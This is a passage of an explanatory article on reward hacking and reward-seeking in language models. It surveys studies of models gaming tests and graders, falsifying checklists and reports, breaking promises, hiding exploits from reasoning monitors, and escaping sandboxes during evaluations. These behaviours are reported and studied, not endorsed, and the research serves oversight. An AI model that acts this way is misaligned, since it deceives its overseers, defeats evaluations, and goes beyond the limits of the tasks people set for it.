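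The limited evidence on the newest models is favourable. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a preregistered study, tested AI agents on 66 tasks of scientific judgment. Higher effort improved scores on the control tasks at every setting tested for GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5.5 models. Those tasks were not designed to make long reasoning fail, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning would still make these models miscount two pieces of fruit.

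## Whether the search extends to loopholes in the scoring

On most problems, only a real solution passes the checker, so higher benchmark scores can't show whether a model has learned to search for real solutions or for anything the checker will accept. Researchers can distinguish the two only on tasks where a model can get credit without doing what the designers wanted.

### Right answers and fooled checkers

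Suppose an exam asks for the solutions of x² − 7x + 12 = 0. One student tries whole numbers instead of using the quadratic formula, and finds 3 and 4. Another writes nonsense and then alters the mark sheet. Both get full marks in a way the examiner didn't intend, but only the first has the right answer.

The first student took an answer-key shortcut, reaching the right answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The term reward hacking can cover both students, but it fits the second better, because that student got credit by exploiting the scoring and breaking the rules. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for a problem in training, when a model settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Researchers also apply it to finished models, which may take similar shortcuts in a test even though they no longer receive rewards.

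Guessing and checking is fine for someone who only needs the two numbers, but a program that only passes its tests is useless to someone who needs it to work.

### Answers without a derivation

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured answer-key shortcuts in maths, physics and chemistry. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. For comparison, they included 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. A panel of language models judged whether each solution replaced an essential step with guessing, enumeration, numerical search or an unsupported claim. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on HLE.

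Those figures include solutions with wrong answers. The table covers the harder problems and shows how many correct answers depended on a shortcut.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct without a shortcut (%) | Share of correct answers using a shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 40.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
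| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 44.1 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi K3 has the most correct answers with a proper derivation.

To check the panel, experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. They found shortcuts in 35.2% of them (45.9% in maths, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry). The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so these figures don't estimate the overall rate. The panel caught 61% of the shortcuts that the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

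Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed shortcuts more often than it reported ones that weren't there. But whether the rates are lower bounds also depends on how common shortcuts are. With these error rates, the panel would flag about 21% of solutions if the true rate were 10%, and it would undercount only if the true rate were above about 30%. The error rates are probably lower on ordinary solutions, though, since the panel flagged hardly anything on the easy problems. A separate correction for an earlier judge, based on the experts' labels, raised the estimates in all three subjects, including from 31% to about 37% in maths.

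### When search is a fair method

One solution that Ren and colleagues flagged as a hack shows how debatable the label can be. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, tested odd numbers near it for primality, and multiplied neighbouring primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues flagged this because the search replaces the intended number theory. But a match proves the answer correct, since a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Their own criteria depend on whether the reasoning establishes the answer independently, and here it does.

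The standard prompt was only an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show the reasoning. It didn't rule out searching, and in games like Countdown, search is the whole task. So there is a good case that searching for an answer is legitimate unless someone forbids it.

The case is weaker when a wrong answer could also pass the check. One model, asked to identify a thallium salt, recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it matched the stated metal content of 81%. The answer was right, but the model's written work didn't rule out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%) by calculating their metal content. Another model guessed a general formula from the first six terms of a sequence. Both models stopped at the first candidate that passed a check.

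Most of the flagged solutions involve little search. Numerical search, enumeration and extrapolating from patterns make up about 25% of the shortcuts in maths and less than 7% in physics and chemistry. In most of the rest, the model asserts a formula or an answer from memory. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that search depends on how easily a candidate answer can be checked. Their flagged rates range from 42% on HLE's maths questions to 16% on PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems.

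Models avoid many of these shortcuts when told to. On a set of hard maths problems, the strictest instruction cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, while accuracy counting only clean solutions fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. The instruction let models decline to answer, and they did so on 27.3% of problems. Of the 13.3 points lost, 6.0 were therefore clean solutions, so the instruction also suppressed some honest work. (The paper's detailed results give smaller falls in maths, from 52.8% to 44.0% overall and from 41.8% to 40.6% for clean solutions.)

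A milder instruction explained how the answers would be graded and allowed exhaustive search where that was the intended method. Across all three subjects, it cut the share of flagged solutions from 22.3% to 12.6%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (34.7% and 35.1%). Many shortcuts therefore seem to result from unclear instructions. But forbidding shortcuts rarely produced a proper solution on the hardest problems, so models probably used them mostly where they could not derive the answer.

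### The link to outcome rewards

Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards encourage models to guess. If a model can't derive an answer, giving up scores 0, while a guess has an expected score equal to its chance of being right, so guessing is never worse than giving up. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as a proof, so GRPO reinforces both equally.

They didn't test this by training a model, and their other results don't clearly support it. GPT-4.1, which answers without a long reasoning trace, had the highest rate of shortcuts. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with 4.8. Differences in ability complicate all of these comparisons, because weaker models get stuck more often and were more likely to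 take a shortcut when stuck. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without credit for guesses.

Some behavior on coding tasks falls between using an answer key and reward hacking. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which asks models to repair faults in real software. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the project's history and restricted internet access, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looking up a working fix is good practice in ordinary programming, but it defeats the purpose of a test meant to measure whether the model can write one.

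Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14. If the model still solved the tasks it had previously solved unaided, it could also write about three quarters of the retrieved fixes itself, and had apparently looked them up because that was easier.

### Trial and error with visible rewards

One experiment shows that the search can extend to loopholes in the scoring. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (October 2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tasks that they could pass only by being dishonest. In one, the model had to report on a checklist for an expensive experiment that was already running. The model was responsible for some of the items and hadn't done them. A checklist that looked complete earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned −1. After a failure, the software showed the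 model its reward, asked it to reflect, and let it try again with the earlier attempts still in context.

GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single tries, but it did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Zero in 10,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, so ten independent tries would produce a falsified checklist at most about 0.3% of the time. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the 2% rate. The three more capable models reached rates of up to 97%, although the two reasoning models among them had only 32 runs each.

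This is nearly the same kind of in-context search that the 2016 slot-machine networks performed, with a reward after every attempt. The result doesn't carry over directly to a closed reasoning trace, where the model sees no reward. The tasks also offered no honest way to succeed, so the models could score only by cheating. The experiment therefore shows that these models can discover a loophole by trial and error, but not whether they would choose it over an honest solution.

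McKee-Reid and colleagues also used reflective runs as training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts from a series of increasingly serious tasks, then gave it single tries at a task in which it could alter its own reward function. In two of three repetitions, the model trained on reflective runs occasionally altered it. Models trained on successful single tries never did, although training for two of those three had stopped early for lack of successes. The numbers are small, but it is plausible that reflection makes a rare exploit frequent enough for training to reinforce.

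In newer work, agents can see a cheat accepted without having submitted it themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models, in which agents worked on shared tasks and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Among agents who rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen only an empty record.

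Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied the same cheat when it was labelled as rejected. Agents searching only for whatever gets accepted should have avoided the rejected cheat. The label had some effect, so acceptance does matter, but a large part of the behaviour looks like imitation of the latest example. A bad example in the context may therefore spread even if the model reasons little about the scoring.

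### Exploits when an honest solution exists

The tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) have honest solutions, which addresses the main weakness of the checklist experiment. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could run commands and read and write files. The prompt didn't mention evaluation or oversight, and the models saw no reward between steps. A hidden program checked the results, and a separate set of rules searched the record of commands and file changes for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. Exploits included reading information meant only for the grader, inventing the results of a skipped step, and interfering with a measurement.

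The benchmark has a standard and a hard version of each task. The hard version takes more work to solve legitimately but has the same loopholes.

| Model | Exploits, standard tasks (%) | Exploits, hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
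| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate rose on the hard tasks for all 13 models. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on those tasks and 12 on the standard ones. This fits the simple explanation that a model searching for any way to finish is more likely to find or choose a loophole when an honest solution takes more steps. The increases for the Claude 4.5 models are too small to be reliable on their own.

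Results from closing the loopholes support the same account. Thaman restricted file access, added checks on each step and protected the grading. This reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The models could evidently do most of these tasks without cheating, so lack of ability explains few of the exploits on the standard versions.

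Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became moderately more common up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Longer chains offer more chances to cheat, so some increase is inevitable. If a model cheats at each step with probability 2%, it cheats at least once in 4% of two-step chains, 10% of five-step chains and 13% of seven-step chains. That increase is gradual, so a constant rate per step wouldn't explain the jump at five.

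Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one checked against data the model can't see. In earlier steps, the model can test its own output and correct it. At step 5 it has to submit work without knowing whether it will pass, and a loophole may look safer. If that is right, weak self-verification encourages cheating as well as limiting accuracy. The evidence is thin because each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65. Chains of much simpler tasks showed a similar trend, which suggests that length itself has some effect.

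### Reasoning training and its confounds

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share a base model, are the most relevant comparison for outcome rewards. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3, and the gap was at least 11 percentage points in all four families of tasks. OpenAI's reasoning models also had higher exploit rates than GPT-4o.

Outcome rewards could explain the gap between R1-Zero and V3, but part of it could also come from V3's training on example answers, which R1-Zero skipped. That training may have taught V3 to follow instructions and respect the purpose of a task. A fair test would add outcome-based training to V3 and change nothing else.

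Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 can also write long reasoning traces, but neither exploited a standard task, which is further evidence against a simple link between reasoning and cheating. Thaman groups them with "production-aligned" models, for which reinforcement learning is one part of a wider process that also trains for safety and helpfulness. The grouping doesn't show which part of that process prevents exploits. Among the models with high exploit rates, o1 and o3 have similar success rates (86.7% and 87.9%), but o3 exploited almost twice as many tasks, so performance doesn't fully explain cheating either.

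The design appears to give each model about 60 scored steps in each family of tasks, so a single exploit should produce a rate of about 1.7%. Yet the paper lists rates as low as 0.4% for V3. This discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on the large gap between V3 and R1-Zero, but it means that differences of less than a percentage point tell us little.

### Longer reasoning and internal signals

None of these experiments tests whether a longer trace makes the same model more likely to cheat. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) came close to testing this in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, using three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. They fine-tuned copies of each model on data in which 0% to 100% of the examples showed reward hacking. They trained a probe to distinguish the activations of copies trained only on hacking examples from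 those of the clean copies.

Wilhelm and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed 64 to 512 tokens of reasoning. In the Llama and Falcon copies trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples, the probe's score was higher when the model reasoned first. The effect was weak or reversed in Qwen and absent in all the clean copies. It also faded in copies trained on 50% or 90% hacking examples, where the score was already high without reasoning. They conclude that extra reasoning can amplify a tendency to hack but doesn't create one.

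A higher probe score doesn't necessarily mean more exploits. The score was averaged over the answer when a model answered directly and over the reasoning when it reasoned first, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the difference between the two kinds of text. These models also learned to hack by imitating examples instead of discovering loopholes through reinforcement learning, and even their longest traces were short by current standards. The result makes it plausible that reasoning brings out a learned habit of exploiting scores, but researchers still need to count exploits at different token budgets.

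### Rates for current models

The gap in reward hacking between developers is now larger than any measured effect of reasoning length. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it tests 20 models for reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from the same test, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

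| Model | Runs with reward hacking (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These rates show that strong reasoning models don't have to exploit these tasks often. The reasons for the differences are less clear, because developers use different training tasks and graders, and train against cheating to different degrees.

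Gray Swan also uses a broad definition, which includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up storage, deleted a large file another team was using, and finished without filing a report. This was harmful, but the agent may have been careless rather than searching for a loophole.

A July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a definition closer to rule-breaking. Five models had to find a hidden string of characters by permitted means. Cheating included looking up existing answers, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated on these cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives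 the cheating rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

In one run, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that contacted an internet service outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage. In a more serious case in July, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In both cases, persistence that would help on a hard but fair problem led the models to go beyond the limits of the task.

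These rates show that searching for a high score still sometimes leads capable models to break the rules, even when their developers try to prevent it. AISI and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions, so the rates can't be used to infer a trend from the GPT-5 models to GPT-6.2.

### What a written trace can show

A trace can show that a model exploited a loophole even when the final answer doesn't. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible traces came with an explicit rationale. The models usually described the exploit as a sensible way to save time or produce a valid submission, and seldom as cheating, so a monitor that looks only for admissions of dishonesty could miss it. The other 28% had no such rationale, so a monitor that reads only the trace might miss those too. Thaman detected exploits from what the models did with commands and files, so detection didn't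 depend on what they wrote about it.

A model can also exploit a loophole in its reward while rarely mentioning it in its reasoning traces. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* described six training set-ups that rewarded a model for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time. In five of the six set-ups, it mentioned the hint in its traces less than 2% of the time, and it sometimes wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

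Following a hint doesn't take a long calculation, so the model had little need to write about it. A search for a loophole that takes many attempts is harder to carry out silently, at least while the model relies on its context to remember what it has tried. Traces are therefore more informative about long searches than about simple habits. But a model that learned an exploit in training can apply it without searching again, and models that reason more inside the network need less text for both. According to 茄子, AISI also found that reading the traces didn't catch every case of cheating.

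Penalizing a trace for discussing an exploit can make the model less likely to discuss it while still rewarding its use. Suppose GRPO samples a group of four traces. Two use the same shortcut and get an outcome reward of 1, but a monitor deducts 0.5 from the one that discusses it. The third solves the problem honestly and gets 1, and the fourth fails and gets 0. The average reward is 0.625, so the trace that discusses the shortcut gets a negative advantage, while the one that uses it silently gets the same positive advantage as the honest solution.

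In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) deliberately penalised a model for writing about its exploits. The model learned to hide its intent and kept exploiting the tests. Google reported an accidental case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the traces would have thought the model had improved greatly. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

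## Does this training teach a general search for whatever succeeds?

A model that edits a test file to make its program pass may have learned one trick for programming tasks, or it may be running a general search that stops at whatever the grader accepts. The two look alike on familiar tasks. On new ones the trick is useless, while a general search could find loopholes that nobody has seen before. The argument for a general search has four steps:

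1. Training reinforces a search procedure as well as particular answers.
2. The procedure carries over to new kinds of task.
3. It takes its target from what the model believes the grader will accept.
4. It doesn't distinguish intended routes to that target from unintended ones.

Each step can be true even if the next one is false. For example, a chess program searches powerfully but only in chess, and a route planner works in any city without any beliefs about a grader.

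### Reinforcing a procedure

The backtracking experiments showed that small models can learn a search procedure for a single game. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training may also reinforce the high-level internal features behind a successful output. It adds that reward can only act on what the model tries, so how a model explores limits which procedures training can select.

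Better search may still be a small part of what a model gains. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) examined agents that answer questions by looking up documents, whose scores RL had raised by up to 32 points. The trained agent and its untrained original answered each question together, splitting four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Selvendran tried all 16 ways of dividing the roles and calculated each role's Shapley value, its average contribution over every order in which the trained agent could take over the roles. For example, with just two roles, if trained reasoning adds 4 points when the untrained agent makes the decisions and 10 points when the trained agent makes them, its Shapley value is 7.

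Query writing accounted for at most 15% of the gain. In larger models and those that already formatted their answers well, more of the gain came from extracting the answer. In smaller base models, the gain depended on combining trained reasoning with trained decisions, which is closer to what the meta-RL account predicts. The gains also depended on search budgets fixed for each task, whereas an agent that had learned to adapt would presumably search more on harder questions.

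### Carrying the procedure to new tasks

The evidence on transfer is mixed. Training on repeated attempts at five games helped a model at Mastermind, which it had never played, but training on Countdown alone left another model unable to solve Sudokus and worse at logic puzzles. The variety of the training tasks may explain the difference, though the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

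In a more realistic case, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours (*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*). During training, instructions in the other models' system prompts produced those behaviours. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. It also worked in a different software environment, on models that had acquired their hidden behaviours through fine-tuning. An auditor tries a line of questioning, judges the reply and changes course, so this is a kind of search that carried over to a new setting, although the task was still auditing.

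Traits may generalize more broadly than skills. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. After 100 steps of GRPO, GPT-OSS-20B showed more of these traits in fields outside its training and retained them better when prompts pushed it to adopt a bad persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training data was too weak for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

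Frontier models can search for solutions in many fields, but their training also covers many fields. They would therefore get similar benchmark scores whether they had learned one general search procedure or a separate one for each field.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

On ordinary tasks, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves like one that aims for what the user wants, because graders usually reward what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two aims by changing models' beliefs about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

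When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 assumed the conflict between grader and user was a test and wrote the code the user would want. So they used synthetic document fine-tuning instead. A language model wrote thousands of invented memos, news articles, style guides and academic papers, all set in a world where a certain claim is true. The researchers then trained the model they were testing to predict this text, as in pre-training. The documents described what people or graders prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour.

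They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. A change in the grader's preference alone proved uninformative, because a model might infer that users want the same thing. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would support EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents had the grader (G) preferring a feature f and a rival authority (D) preferring its opposite. In a second copy, the preferences were the other way round. Then

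grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means the grader's preference had more influence than the rival's. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, included as a control that should matter little. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of documents, half for each authority.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version, and the original model already favoured the grader. The method may be better at tracking changes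 in one model's loyalty than at measuring that loyalty in absolute terms.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main test used four checkpoints from different stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints in every pair that included it. In the other pairs the gap changed little, so the later checkpoints probably weren't just better at absorbing documents. The researchers tested several other explanations, and none accounted for the rise.

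The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about broken promises. It was smaller, and sometimes absent, on a set of ethical dilemmas and on Agentic Coding, the task closest to ordinary programming work. Models may have recalled the documents less often on these two, so the weaker results are hard to interpret.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In the broken-promises task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish the job without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these roles. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

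| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty (%) | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Believing that the grader wanted completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

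The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same rate before reading any documents as the 87% measured afterward, so believing that the grader wanted completion didn't make it more dishonest. The opposite belief had a large effect, making the model keep its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the job done. Højmark and colleagues worry that this kind of honesty depends on the model thinking that honesty earns reward, and may disappear when the model thinks nobody is grading.

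They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with outcome rewards until they cheated by editing test files. The average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original GPT-OSS 120B to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These averages cover one style feature on short Python tasks, but the gap also rose for the other features and on most of the other tasks. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so wouldn't explain why the models became more responsive to which loops a grader preferred.

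Still, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account of the study, stresses that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker can also behave well if it thinks good behaviour earns reward.

The study supports the claim that beliefs about the grader can determine what a model aims for, at least for o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues point out that it covers a single training run and mostly short tasks. Anthropic reports related evidence that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones, and does so increasingly over training. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Højmark and colleagues classify this as evidence of awareness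 of the grader, which is weaker than evidence of reward-seeking.

A bigger gap in the argument is that choosing quotation marks takes no search. The promise task comes closer to requiring it, since the model has to choose between failing honestly and succeeding by a forbidden route, but the model can see that route without searching for it. The experiments show that beliefs about the grader affect which option a model picks, but not that the same beliefs would direct a long process of trying, checking and revising.

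### Intended and unintended routes

Taken literally, the last step of the argument is false for the late o3 checkpoint. In one trace, the model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, worked out that the grader would run unit tests, and described its own plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out. So it could tell the intended route from the unintended one, but it took the unintended one anyway. In another example from the same checkpoint, published by OpenAI, the model had been told not to write code and considered whether anyone would know if it did and whether there was a penalty. A more defensible version of the step is that the distinction has little effect on what the model does unless it expects the grader to enforce it.

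Rosu and Wang's auditor shows how readily a model learns to exploit a flawed reward. They first rewarded it either for how concerning its findings looked or for identifying the planted behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included some models with no planted behaviour. This reward was harder to exploit, and false alarms stayed rare. The same kind of training produced a dishonest auditor or a useful one depending on what it rewarded, as one would expect if the procedure itself isn't biased towards either.

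OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model's persistence led it to take unauthorized actions during internal use, outside deliberate tests, and that the company paused access to the model.

Other experiments suggest that models can learn a task without also learning to cheat. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, used an imperfect monitor to flag cheating during training. Updates from flagged traces changed only a set of extra parameters, which the researchers removed after training. This prevented cheating, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), the paper on this method, reports RL experiments on models with 135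 million to 8 billion parameters. It also describes training Qwen3-32B to imitate frontier-model traces that included cheating, without the model learning to cheat.

If cheating and honest solving were one inseparable search, removing the cheating should have damaged the honest solving. But the method actively separates them, so they may be much more entangled after ordinary training. Undetected cheats also disappeared along with detected ones, which would make sense if different cheats share some internal mechanisms. That sharing would be a limited kind of generality.

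### What regret and progress rewards change

Cumulative regret and progress rewards favour traces in which each stretch helps, so they mainly strengthen the claim that training reinforces a procedure. They add less support to the claim about transfer. Models that keep making progress may cope better with longer budgets, but Qu and colleagues tested this on maths, the subject they had trained the models on.

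Neither objective affects where the target comes from or whether the route is legitimate, since both still depend on the checker's verdict. The objectives do change which loopholes training favours. Suppose an honest approach has a 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 chance of acceptance after each of four episodes, while a model that finds a loophole in its second episode has 0.2, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The expected outcome reward is 0.15 higher for the loophole. Against a comparator that always succeeds, the honest approach has a regret of 2.0 and the loophole has 0.95. If the model stays at 0.2 until it finds the loophole in the fourth episode, its regret is 2.45, higher than that of the honest approach. These objectives therefore add pressure towards quick exploits and some pressure against exploits that need long probing.

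### Which traits training selects

Whether reward-seeking spreads during training depends on how it compares with everything else that earns reward. Some researchers now study this with the mathematics of evolution, starting from the Price equation, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) writes as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄

For reasoning traces, z is how strongly a trace shows some trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies the trace's probability, and a bar marks an average. The first term, selection, is positive if traces with the trait get more reinforcement than others. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait within a given trace, which can happen if the network represents the same text differently after training. The equation correctly splits a change into these two terms, but predicting a change requires further assumptions about w and Δz.

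For a trait that a trace either has or lacks, assume that training multiplies each trace's probability by 1 + η × advantage, with an average advantage of zero and no transmission. The trait's share p of all traces then changes by

η × p(1 − p) × (average advantage with the trait − average advantage without it)

For the same difference in advantage, a trait found in half of all traces spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1%. Under the formula, a trait also only has to correlate with reward to spread. For example, a habit of mentioning the grader can spread because it tends to appear in traces that succeed for other reasons.

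*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this accounting on features inside a model. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on school maths for 20 steps and kept its internal representation of any given text fixed, which removes transmission. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and path varied between features.

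The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to forecast a training run from its starting point. According to the equation, reward should rise at a rate proportional to the spread of rewards among answers to the same question, and stop rising when that spread is gone. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. So the starting model and the reward together predict much of what RL will do, at least for one training recipe.

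Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce trait selection decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report verifying it across RL pipelines and models.

One such pressure may come from the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start. A simpler calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose each update doubles the weight of whatever strategy succeeded, and a general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than a habit that works in only one environment. After 20 updates in a single environment, the general strategy is still 1,000 times rarer, because both have doubled 20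 times. If the 20 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each local habit doubles only twice, while the general strategy doubles 20 times because it works in all of them. It ends up about 260 times as common as any one habit.

The calculation assumes that what the model learns about a general strategy in one environment transfers fully to the others, and there isn't good evidence for this. It also applies to every general strategy, including understanding the request and carrying it out honestly, which works in most environments too and is probably far more common at the start of training. A perfect grader would reward this honest strategy as much as reward-seeking, so variety alone gives no reason to expect training to favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking's advantage comes from environments where the grader accepts something other than what the designers wanted, so adding varied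 environments is riskier when their graders are flawed.

A toy model also can't show whether variety has this effect in real training. The o3 result doesn't test the hypothesis either, because it compares different amounts of training rather than narrow and varied training.

### The case against a general searcher

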